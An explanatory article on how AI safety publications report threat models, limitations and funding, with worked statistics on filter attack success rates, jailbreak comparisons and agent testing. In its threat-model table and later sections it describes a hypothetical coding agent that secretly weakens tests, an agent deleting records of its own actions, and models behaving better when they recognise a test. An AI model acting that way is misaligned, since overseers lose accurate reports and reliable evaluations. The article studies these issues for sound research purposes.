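# Reporting limitations, threat models and funding in AI safety research

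## What AI safety publications are and what they are asked to disclose

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause harm and what might prevent it. A safety publication is any public document that makes a research claim about those risks or the safeguards against them, whether or not it was peer reviewed. These publications range from nine-page conference papers to company documents of hundreds of pages. To judge any of them, a reader needs to know which danger the authors studied, what their evidence leaves open, and who paid for the work or had a stake in its outcome.

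A hypothetical company announces that "our safeguard blocks 98% of harmful requests", where the safeguard is a filter that screens what people type into a chatbot. The figure is precise but almost useless on its own.

One thing missing is a threat model, a statement of who or what could cause harm, with what abilities and access, by what route, and what harm would follow. If users type one harmful request and give up when the filter stops it, 98% is a good result. It is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts in which an attack gets a system to do what its safeguards should prevent, is 2% here. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes one half at 35 attempts and reaches about 87% at 100. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from failures will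 do better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps sending the same request may do worse. Without a threat model, the reader cannot tell which of these cases the company tested.

The test itself may also have limitations, which are features of a study that narrow what its results support or how far they apply. Suppose the company tried 50 requests and the filter stopped 49, or 98%. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 90% to 99.6%. All 50 requests might have been in English. The company also might not have measured how often the filter stops harmless requests, in which case a filter that refused everything would have scored 100%.

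The reader also does not know who paid for the test. A funding statement lists the money and in-kind support, such as free model access, computing time or staff help, that made the reported work possible. A competing interest, or conflict of interest, is a financial or personal tie outside the work itself that could influence it or appear to. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to declare both in the final version of an accepted paper. The organisers of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed venue for research on making AI systems act in line with human values, thank two philanthropic funds for money and the company NTT Research for in-kind support, without specifying what the company gave. If the filter's maker paid the testers and picked the 50 requests, a reader has reason to look harder at how it picked them, though the 98% figure may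 still be right.

### The kinds of publication and who checks them

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and conference referees probably do the most systematic checking that most safety papers get. At NeurIPS, authors anonymously submit up to nine pages of main text and complete a mandatory checklist on matters such as reproducibility, ethics and effects on society. They must leave out acknowledgements at this stage, so referees judge the work without seeing a funding statement. Referees may read the supplementary material but need not. An ethics committee comments on papers that a referee flags but cannot reject them. Conferences on language processing share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, under which the limitations section goes inside the paper but does not count towards the page limit, so authors can discuss weaknesses without losing space for results.

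Journals work more slowly than conferences and, at their best, more thoroughly. The Alignment Journal began inviting selected authors to submit in 2026. Its editors' criteria for correctness include stating caveats as prominently as their seriousness warrants, in the abstract if necessary. A referee also writes a second, public abstract for each accepted paper, describing its strengths and weaknesses for prospective readers. In an earlier plan, the journal's founders called the referees at machine-learning conferences rushed and weakly motivated, and proposed to pay their own roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper. This criticism calls for some caution, since the founders are building a competitor to those conferences. The journal's standards will also apply to only part of the field, because the editors decline, without review, evaluations that bring no theoretical or conceptual advance, and attack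 and defence results that do not engage with theory. They would decline, for example, a paper whose only finding was that a filter stopped 49 requests out of 50.

A preprint is a paper that its authors post online themselves, often before or during peer review. Most preprints in this field go to arXiv, a free public server. Its moderators are volunteers with expertise in the subject, who check that a submission is in the right subject area and likely to interest researchers. They can decline work that lacks original research. arXiv's *Volunteer Moderators* page describes a typical day as ten papers in about ten minutes and states that moderators are not referees. That leaves too little time to check whether a paper is missing a threat model. The Decoder, a technology news outlet, reported that arXiv's computer science section now takes review articles and position papers only after a journal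 or conference has accepted them through peer review. This rule does not apply to reports of new experiments.

The same work often appears as both a preprint and a conference paper. NeurIPS allows preprints that name their authors, and the Alignment Journal requires one for every submission. Because the NeurIPS funding statement goes in the final version, someone who reads only the preprint may not see it.

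Forum and blog posts face even more varied checks. A company alone decides what appears on its own blog. The AI Alignment Forum is a discussion site where established researchers publish arguments and early results. According to the forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a page of answers from about 2021, some 50 to 100 members can post without review, while everyone else's submissions wait for a decision that may take a few days. Readers then vote and comment, but only a few posts get close expert scrutiny this way. The Alignment Journal's founders make the same complaint about informal publishing in general.

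Developers also describe their own models in documents that their staff write and that no editor or outside referee has to approve. A model report, also called a system card or model card, describes a model's tests and safeguards. In a risk report, the developer also argues how large the remaining risk from its models is. Some of what developers know never becomes public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers give governments their published system cards together with confidential details of training runs still under way. Such a confidential filing might be franker than a public report, but it is not a safety publication, and outside readers cannot use it.

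An outside evaluator is an organisation, separate from the developer, that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims. Its report may not have been peer reviewed, and it usually depends on the developer for access to the model.

### How far conference rules reach

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a count from November 2026, gives some idea of whose rules matter for peer-reviewed work. It covers the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers by main focus, and a second pass removed those in which safety was only a minor topic. That left 2,182 safety papers, including 34 from 2020 and 1,282 from 2025, when they made up 6.4% of all accepted papers.

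Of the 2,182, 97.1% appeared at seven conferences on machine learning and language processing: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. The other 63 papers appeared at three conferences on AI ethics. It would be easy to read too much into that percentage. The same seven conferences supplied about 97.5% of all the papers in the sample, safety or not, so safety researchers show no special preference for them. The figure is still useful for a practical question. The organisers of seven conferences set the disclosure rules for some 2,119 of the 2,182 papers, and a change in what those few bodies require would reach nearly all the work of this kind. (The 2026 NeurIPS rules came too late to govern any paper in the count.)

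Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, as well as the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which probably contain many safety tests. They defined safety narrowly, focusing on misuse, misalignment and loss of control in highly capable systems. Their count also depends on a language model's judgement of whether safety is central to a paper, which is hard to automate. A second model agreed with the first 85% of the time, but agreement was only moderate once the researchers corrected for chance (a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement).

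In an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large indexes of academic literature up to November 2023, followed up references from 11 influential papers, and ended with 383 papers under a much broader definition of safety. They acknowledge that focusing on peer-reviewed work misses a significant part of the field, including preprints, research from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Neither count gives a total for the field or systematically covers company reports, which contain much of the public evidence about the most capable models and are not subject to conference rules.

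### Reproducibility, independence and accuracy

Disclosure is easy to confuse with other things readers want from research, such as reproducibility, which means that somebody else can rerun the work and get the same result. Silva and Oduro name the models they used and the weak points in their labels, but they promised their code and data only once a venue had accepted the paper. A reader could therefore know the study's limits before being able to repeat it. Conversely, the company with the filter could make its result reproducible by releasing all 50 requests and a program that returns 98% every time, yet never mention who paid for the test.

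Disclosing an interest lets readers allow for it but does not make an author independent. Kolt and colleagues wrote about what AI developers should report. Two of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, itself an AI developer, and Kolt did the work there. The paper discloses these ties on its first page, so readers can consider them when they weigh its proposals, such as sharing commercially sensitive details with governments but not with rival companies.

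A claim is accurate if it is true. A false claim can come with full disclosures, and the filter might stop 98% of harmful requests even if its maker disclosed nothing. Disclosure helps readers check whether a claim is true. For example, someone who knows that every test request was in English knows to try the filter in French.

### Reporting guidelines and the example of medicine

A reporting guideline is a list, usually agreed by a group of experts, of what a given kind of publication should state. The best-known example is CONSORT, a medical guideline dating from 1996 that covers randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients receive which treatment. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues prepared the current edition, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), by putting possible changes to more than 300 researchers, editors, clinicians and patient representatives in a three-round survey, then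 discussing the results with 30 invited experts over two days.

The list has 30 items. Under item 5a, authors state their sources of funding and other support, such as a supply of drugs, and the funders' role in designing, running, analysing and reporting the trial. Item 5b covers the authors' own conflicts of interest and is new in the 2025 edition, almost three decades after the first. Item 30 covers limitations, including possible bias, imprecision and how far the findings apply to other patients. No item corresponds to a threat model. The closest are those on setting, eligibility and treatment, which cover who received what and where. A guideline for AI safety would need a separate item on the attacker or failure that the authors had in mind.

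CONSORT sets a minimum standard for reporting and does not certify a trial's quality. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* that the guideline "does not specify correct methods to be applied universally", and that readers must still evaluate the investigators' decisions for themselves. Item 20a, for example, requires authors to state who was kept unaware of which patients got which treatment, a precaution against wishful judgement. A trial report that answers "nobody" satisfies the item as fully as one that answers "the patients, the doctors and the analysts", even though the second trial is much better protected against bias. A score based on the number of items satisfied would not reflect this difference.

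Some evidence suggests that such lists improve reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which 25 of 27 checklist items were reported more completely in journals that endorse CONSORT than in those that don't. They concede that this cannot prove that endorsement caused the difference. Journals that endorse CONSORT may attract more careful authors or employ stricter editors.

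The NeurIPS checklist is the closest thing to CONSORT that most AI safety researchers encounter, and it too sets only a minimum. The conference tells reviewers that answering "no" to a question is typically not grounds for rejection, and that they should generally reward authors for being open about limitations. But the checklist covers all of machine learning, so researchers complete the same form for a paper on sorting photographs as for one on keeping a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon.

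## Threat models in safety papers

In security research, a threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can access, how much they can spend, how often they can try, and what counts as success.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing the defences of machine-learning systems, describes a threat model in terms of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Goals can be broad or narrow. Someone attacking an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, might accept any wrong label or need a specific one. Someone who writes a malicious program wants a virus scanner to label it harmless, and gains nothing when the scanner flags a harmless program by mistake. A chatbot user who wants any rude sentence has an easier goal than one who wants accurate help with a particular crime.

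Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A filter that relies on a hidden list of forbidden words would fail the second condition, because a patient user can find the words by trial and error.

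An attacker's capabilities depend first on access to the model. A member of the public can type into a chat window, while a paying developer can use a program to send thousands of requests and can adjust some settings. Someone with a copy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it without the company's filter. The attacker's budget includes time, skill, money and computing power. It limits the number of attempts, and the defender can limit them further by closing accounts or slowing down users who send too many requests.

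The definition of a successful attack is easy to overlook. If a chatbot responds to a request for help with a scam with a vague paragraph about persuasion, one tester may count this as a success and another may not.

### Where the demand for explicit statements came from

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning system err. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to a picture too small for people to notice could make a classifier label it differently. Dozens of papers then proposed defences, and other researchers soon broke many of them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported successful attacks on seven. It recommended precise, realistic threat models which assume that the attacker at least knows the model's architecture and training method and can send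 it queries.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned whether the threat studied in this research was real. They surveyed well over fifty papers on defences and found nearly the same threat model in all of them, though they often had to infer it from a paper's tests because the paper did not state it. In this model, the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only by a small mathematical distance. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could see, and found none. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen, since their viewers don't mind.

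Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defence for a program that reads handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it under the usual rules, which limit the size of the changes to an image. Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit and altered the background of each image, leaving the digit easy to read, and their attack succeeded every time. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at random, needed a median of six queries and no knowledge of the model.

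Carlini and colleagues put a precise threat model near the top of their checklist a year later, mainly so that other researchers could prove a claim wrong. If researchers call a defence robust without setting limits on the attacker, the claim may be trivially false, because an attacker with unlimited powers could tamper with the model itself. Or it may be impossible to test, because the researchers can dismiss every counterexample as outside their intended scope. Equally, someone who defeats a defence with a kind of change outside its stated threat model has learned something useful but has not refuted the claim.

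The systems under attack have changed since then. In 2019 an attacker typically started from somebody else's photograph, and a program could check for success by comparing two labels. A chatbot user can type anything, which puts them closer to the email spammers whom Gilmer and colleagues discuss, who can write whatever they like as long as the email still delivers the advertisement. Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is also a matter of judgement, which testers often leave to another AI model. The number of attempts and the reliability of the judge therefore matter much more for chatbots than the permitted size of a change.

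### Repeated attempts

For the hypothetical filter that stops 98% of harmful requests, the formula 1 − 0.98ᵏ gives these chances of at least one success in k independent attempts:

| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 228 | 99% |

The formula can also be used to calculate how strong a filter must be to meet a given risk limit. If a company will accept at most a 5% chance that any of 100 attempts succeeds, its filter must stop about 99.95% of attempts, letting through roughly one in 2,000 instead of one in 50.

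The most obvious reason independence fails is that some requests get past a filter more easily than others. Suppose a tester sends many different requests once each and 2% get through. If every request has a 2% chance each time, an attacker who picks one and sends it 100 times has the 87% chance in the table. If instead 2% of the requests always get through and the others never do, the attacker's chance is still only 2%. If half the requests have a 4% chance and the other half have none, the attacker's chance is about 49%. As long as each request keeps its own fixed chance, the formula gives an upper limit for an attacker who only repeats one request.

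That limit does not hold for attackers who reword their requests. If 2% of wordings always work, an attacker who tries 100 random wordings again has an 87% chance of at least one success, and one who learns from each refusal may do better. Some chatbots can be set to give the same answer to the same text every time, in which case an attacker gains nothing by repeating a request.

The defender affects the calculation too. If a company closes an account after five refused requests, an attacker with one account has about a 10% chance of success, and their overall chance depends mainly on how many accounts they can open. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) describes such obstacles in Facebook's spam defences, which have four layers. The first checks for automated activity and blocks people who query the system repeatedly over a short time. A blocked spammer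 typically cannot tell which layer caught them, so they learn less from each failure than they would in a laboratory test of a single classifier.

### Comparing attack success rates

Researchers often compare attack success rates without keeping the number of attempts the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a case from an earlier paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways of getting a chatbot from Meta's 2023 Llama 2 family to comply with harmful requests. Their own method, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for the rival method, an automated search for text to add to the request.

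The rival method got one response per request, while the new method got 392 (eight under each of 49 settings), from which a scoring program picked the most promising. A request with a 1% chance of success on a single try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. They show that these results cannot establish which method is better, but not that the new method is worse.

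Their own experiments show how much repeated sampling alone can raise the success rate. They took 100 harmful requests and sampled 49 responses to each under each of the 49 settings. The average success rate on a single try stayed around 20%, except at the settings with the most randomness. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as randomness increased. Many requests had become less likely to work, while others had gone from practically no chance of success to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

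In another test they sent 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each on a highly random setting, and 83% succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues, who wrote those requests, had compared 17 attack methods and reported 88% for the best, also counting a request as successful if any of about 50 tries worked. Most of the other methods scored below 60% on Llama 2. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a reader who saw only the 88% might not realize that repeating the unaltered requests works nearly as often. Llama 2 is an old model, so its rates are little guide to current systems, but the problem with the comparison does not depend on the model's age.

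A judge's errors can distort a comparison even when the number of attempts is equal. If the true success rate is α, and the judge correctly labels a share T of successes but counts a share F of failures as successes, the expected measured rate is Tα + F(1 − α). Suppose the judge used to test the hypothetical filter correctly labels 95% of successes and miscounts 5% of failures. With a true rate of 2%, the company would measure about 6.8%, and most of the apparent successes would be miscounted failures. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge misses more successes on one system and counts more failures as successes on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They therefore ask researchers to report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack method.

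The requests may also be poor examples of the threat. Chu and colleagues chose requests meant to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that helpful answers to the ten requests on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might in seven, and clearly would not in two. A high success rate on such a list is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is unsafe.

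Chouldechova and colleagues propose defining a threat model by an exact rule for success, the population of harmful requests that the test samples from, and the conditions of the attack. Once these are fixed, an attack success rate estimates a definite quantity, and readers can check whether two papers estimated the same one.

### Misuse and misalignment

Some safety papers are about misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm. The threat model for misuse has to extend beyond the conversation with the chatbot. It should specify the actor and their resources, the capability they lack without the system, and the harm that would follow if they gained it. The missing capability matters because a chatbot adds little danger if it helps people do something they could easily do already.

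In misalignment cases, the system itself acts against its developers' or users' intentions. There is no outside attacker to describe, so authors have to state how the system might come to act badly and under what conditions. The table gives a hypothetical example of each kind.

| Part of the threat model | Misuse: fraudsters with a chatbot | Misalignment: a coding agent at a company |
|---|---|---|
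| Who or what causes harm | Three people who run email scams and do not write their victims' language well | An AI agent that repairs the company's software |
| Goal, or origin of the behaviour | They want messages that look as if a victim's bank wrote them | Training rewarded the agent when its code passed tests, so it may have learned to get passes by any means |
| Knowledge | They know that the chatbot has a filter and see its refusals, but do not know how it works | It can read the tests, but does not know which changes a person will review |
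| Access and resources | Ordinary paid accounts, $500 and one month, with no copy of the weights | It can edit code and tests and run programs, but cannot reach the internet |
| Missing capability, or triggering condition | Fluent, personal writing in large volume | The agent cannot finish a task honestly within its time limit |
| Attempts or opportunities | 100 wordings of each request, spread over 20 accounts | 1,000 tasks a week, of which a person reviews one in ten |
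| What counts as success, or failure | A fluent reader takes the message for a real one, and the group can send it unedited | The agent weakens or removes a test without telling anyone |
| Harm | Several hundred people lose savings | Faulty code reaches the payment system, which overcharges customers |
| Outside the scope | Bank employees, and groups that already have fluent writers | Deliberate sabotage, and agents that work together |

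The misuse column largely determines the experiment. Testers should ask for scam messages, try up to 100 wordings, and have fluent readers judge the results. They should also find out how convincing the group's messages would be without the chatbot. Otherwise they cannot tell how much the missing capability matters. A good result would support a claim about small groups of fraudsters, but not about a criminal organisation that runs its own copy of a model.

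STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, requires developers to state the threat. For more dangerous forms of misuse, however, authors may have good reason to leave parts of the table vague, and some experts advise against publishing full threat models.

In a threat model for misalignment, the number of opportunities to misbehave replaces the number of attempts. If a coding agent cheats on one task in 1,000 and the cases are independent, it has a 63% chance of cheating at least once in a week of 1,000 tasks. Independence is an especially poor assumption here, because every copy of the agent has the same weights. An impossible deadline that leads one copy to cheat could lead hundreds to do so on the same day, after months without any cheating.

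Naming the condition also makes the behaviour easier to find. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases. Testers who suspect that impossible deadlines cause the problem can give the agent 500 of them and see what it does. They should also state whether the agent could have recognised that it was being tested, since such an agent might behave well only during tests.

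### The attackers researchers assume and the ones companies meet

Most of the systematic evidence on how researchers handle threat models comes from computer security. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) examined 30 papers from the previous ten years at four leading security conferences. The papers applied machine learning to tasks such as detecting malicious software or network intruders. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten pitfalls, and they agreed well even before discussing their differences (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832, where 1 is perfect agreement).

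More than half of the papers that Arp and colleagues examined had, at least in part, what they call an inappropriate threat model. They use the term for papers that neglected attacks on the learning system itself, such as corrupting its training data, so a paper could describe an attacker in detail and still be counted. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of all the instances that the reviewers found. Arp and colleagues chose the papers as representative examples and did not sample at random, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the field. When they wrote to the papers' 135 authors, 49 replied and on average agreed with 63% of the findings.

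Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed a larger set of 88 papers, which included every paper on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at the same four conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% of the papers included experiments on real systems, and 27% did not mention costs to either attacker or defender. In slides for a 2023 talk on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, they add that only three of the 88 papers gave a cost in dollars and that none measured human effort.

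Apruzzese and colleagues also found that common terms had no fixed meaning. Many papers describe an attacker as "white-box", meaning one who can see inside the system, or "black-box", meaning one who cannot. One team's white-box attacker knew the training data, another team's did not, and a third team called almost exactly that second case "gray-box". One paper gave its attacker both "no access" and "API access" to the same model in a single sentence (an API is a channel through which programs send requests). Apruzzese and colleagues suggest dropping these terms and stating, for each component of the system, whether the attacker's knowledge of it is perfect, limited or zero, and whether they can read it, change it or only send queries. For the hypothetical filter, this would mean describing what the attacker knows about the filter separately from what they know about the chatbot behind it.

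Apruzzese and colleagues studied real attacks using records from a security company whose software detects phishing pages, fake websites that trick people into giving away passwords. In July 2022 the software could not confidently classify 9,174 pages that imitated 40 commonly targeted websites. The researchers reviewed about half of these pages, stopping once they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as changing the style of the company's name (25 cases), blurring a logo (23) and cropping one (20). The researchers thought it unlikely that the attackers had used the mathematical methods common in the academic literature, but admitted they could not prove this.

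This result also calls for caution because the sample contains only pages about which the detector was unsure. It would not include a sophisticated attack that made the detector confidently accept a fake page, so the study is better evidence that simple tricks are common than that advanced ones are rare. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, also see a gap between research and practice, noting that researchers often study a model in isolation although companies use it as one part of a larger system.

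The effort an attack takes is hard to measure, even for people who try. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants had to disguise ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors, and the organisers ranked the successful teams by how few queries they had used. The winners, a team of two, needed 320 queries and finished on day 42. A single person who needed 608 queries came third but had finished by day 12. The winning attack may well have taken more work despite using fewer queries, but the winners had deliberately waited to see how their rivals did, so the number of days probably overstates their effort.

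Researchers disagree about whether a threat model should account for the time and resources an attack takes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Carlini and colleagues want testers to imagine an attacker who will spend as long as it takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reply that every system falls to an attacker with enough resources, and that the purpose of security is to make attacks require a lot of them.

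The stricter standard is right for a claim that nobody can break a defence. If a company claims only that its filter deters small-time fraudsters, the cost of an attack is central, and raising it from ten dollars to ten thousand may be enough.

### Risk modelling in developers' safety frameworks

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks describing how they intend to identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of these on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 10% meant that a company had barely mentioned a subject, 25% meant partial coverage, and 50% meant moderately good coverage with important gaps.

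Some of the criteria deal with risk modelling, which means working out the steps by which an AI system could lead to harm. Meta scored 41%, xAI 31%, and the other ten companies between 4% and 29%. Meta did best because it gave concrete scenarios for each catastrophic outcome. For example, it described how a fully automated break-in at a company with good computer security might happen, and which AI capabilities would make it possible. No company published estimates of how likely or how severe its scenarios were. None scored above 10% for committing to update its risk models with what its testers discover when they attack its systems.

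A company can describe a threat well and do little about it. xAI came second on risk modelling but scored 5% on risk treatment, the part of the assessment that covers safeguards. Stelling and colleagues graded what the frameworks commit companies to, not whether the commitments were well designed or whether the companies kept them. They also excluded model reports, so a company got no credit for a detailed threat scenario published only there. Anthropic's scores apply to the May 2025 version of its framework, which it replaced in February 2026. The paper discloses that the graders' organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its framework.

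*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and related fields. It points out that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to use state-of-the-art risk modelling methods without defining them, and that experts have not agreed on what those methods are. Two of its authors, Murray and Papadatos, also worked on the grading, so the two papers are not independent. The workshop paper still helps to explain the low scores. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor's parts might fail, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings where nobody can write such a list in advance.

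### Exploratory research

Researchers who have just noticed a strange behaviour may not know who could exploit it or whether it would ever do harm. If referees insist on a precise threat, they may end up favouring dangers that people already understand. Something similar happened when Cohere left self-replicating and autonomous AI out of its framework, partly because, in its view, studies of these risks often lacked clear threat models. It is fair to criticise a study for lacking a threat model, but the omission is not evidence that the danger is small.

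Gilmer and colleagues are among the sternest critics of vague threats, but they regard a rough outline of the threat as the minimum for work that claims to improve security, and they call their own scenarios sketches. Researchers with another purpose can state that purpose instead. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, defends research on tiny changes to pictures as basic science that may later matter for security.

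Chouldechova and colleagues likewise exempt researchers who want only to show that a behaviour can occur. These researchers do not need a success rate or a representative sample of requests, but they can still state their assumptions. If an AI agent deletes a record of its own actions once in 500 runs, researchers could state in a few lines that no attacker was involved, that the agent had permission to delete files, that its instructions had told it to avoid leaving errors on record, and that nobody yet knows whether it would do the same in ordinary use. Another team could then remove the instruction about errors and see whether the behaviour disappears.

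Stated assumptions help only if later researchers remember them. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the game of making small changes to pictures meant it as a toy problem and hoped its solutions would carry over to other settings. The best solutions did not seem to, but by then many authors were describing these changes as a serious security threat, often without asking whether any real attacker would keep to the game's rules.

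## Limitations statements

A safety paper's threat model describes the danger the researchers had in mind. Readers also need to know how far the evidence goes, which authors usually explain in a limitations section or in remarks spread through the paper.

A useful limitations statement names the feature of the study that causes the problem and the claim that it weakens. It also gives the direction and likely size of the effect, and describes what further work would remove it. *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies* (Puhan, Akl and colleagues, 2012) asks medical researchers for much the same, including their reasoning about the direction and size of any bias, so that readers can disagree with it. Because these researchers ran the study and know the subject, they are often better placed than anyone else to make this judgement.

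The direction in which a limitation biases a result matters, because some limitations make the result more convincing. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests whether AI systems that review scientific papers can spot contradictions. The researchers had a language model write and insert the contradictions, and they concede that unnatural wording might give them away. That should have made the test easier, yet the systems still did poorly. All of them did even worse on real mistakes, which supports the researchers' view that the inserted contradictions were easier to spot.

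*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) is a good example of tying a limitation to a claim. Each of its two collections has only 15 papers, all from one day in one field and none longer than 20 pages. The researchers therefore present their error rates as estimates for those collections. They add that the results do not measure a review's overall quality, because the test covers only errors with a clear right answer, such as faulty arithmetic.

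Even people who study limitations statements often write vague ones. In *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to grade other AI systems, and warned that biases in such grading "could affect the accuracy and reliability of the overall evaluation". A reader cannot tell whether the grader was too harsh or too generous. Their results would have supported a more specific warning, because all five AI systems scored between 6 and 16 percentage points lower when people graded a random sample of 100 examples than they had with the AI grader.

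### A worked example: 300 test runs without a harmful act

A limitations statement is uninformative if it would be true of almost any test. For example, if a company gives an AI agent 300 office tasks, sees no harmful act, and reports this result with the caveat that "more testing is needed", readers learn nothing from the caveat about that particular test.

If an agent has a probability p of doing harm in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. A company that sees no harm in 300 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%.

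A rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 harmful acts in a million uses. The 1% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. But an agent that does harm once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without a harmful act, and it would do harm about 1,000 times in a million uses. To lower the upper limit to one in a million, the company would need about three million runs without a harmful act.

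The upper limit also depends on how the company ran the test. If it ran 30 different tasks ten times each, and the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the task, the company has closer to 30 independent observations than 300, and the upper limit is about 10%. If reviewers miss one harmful act in five, the limit for 300 independent runs rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

A more serious assumption is that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in real use. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) found that models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and that this awareness made them less likely to break rules covertly. Suppose the company's agent recognises 240 of the 300 runs as tests and behaves well in those regardless of what it would do in real use. Only the other 60 runs are then evidence about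 real use, and the upper limit rises to about 5%, or 50,000 harmful acts in a million uses. If the agent recognises every test, the company has no upper limit, and more runs of the same kind would not provide one.

The company could set out its limitations like this:

| Feature of the study | Claim it weakens | Direction and size | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 300 runs | The agent is safe enough for a million uses | The true rate could be as high as 1%, or 10,000 harmful acts | 30,000 clean runs would lower the limit to 0.01% |
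| 30 tasks, each run ten times | The true rate is at most 1% | The limit could be as high as 10% | 300 different tasks |
| The agent may recognise tests | The result applies to real use | The rate in real use is probably higher, by an unknown amount | Tasks copied from real work, with a check on whether the agent can tell them apart from real ones |

### The REAL ML procedure

Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022), in *REAL ML*, developed a four-step procedure to help machine-learning researchers find and describe the limitations of their work. The team, all employees or interns at Microsoft, refined it through interviews and a survey with 30 researchers. The procedure is meant to be used on one paper at a time, while it is being written.

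1. **Look for sources (about 15 minutes).** The researchers note constraints they could not avoid, such as a lack of time or data, and anything that went wrong. They then go through nine points at which they made decisions, from who joined the team to how they measured results. They also read a list of seven common types of limitation.
2. **List the limitations (about 30 minutes).** They enter every limitation they can think of in a worksheet, with its type and source.
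3. **Explore each one (about 10 minutes per limitation).** They write down what they could have done instead, with the advantages and drawbacks. They also consider what reviewers, other researchers, people who build products and people affected by those products need to know.
4. **Write a draft (about 25 minutes).** They turn the worksheet into text, giving priority to whatever most affects the validity of the findings.

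The seven types are fidelity to the real problem, generalizability, robustness to small changes, reproducibility, resource requirements, tensions between values such as accuracy and simplicity, and vulnerability to mistakes and misuse. Smith and colleagues put the sources first because participants who began with the types stuck too closely to the examples. The whole procedure would take about 100 minutes with three limitations to explore, as in the table above.

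In one of the worksheet's examples, researchers hired online workers to label comments on a social media site as toxic or not. They could have asked the site's own users or given the workers more detailed instructions. Because they did neither, their claims apply only to what those workers considered toxic.

The worksheet has no column for the direction or size of an effect, though adding one would be easy. One of its three examples mentions a direction, but a researcher could still complete the worksheet for the office agent, note that 300 runs is a small number, and never work out the 1%.

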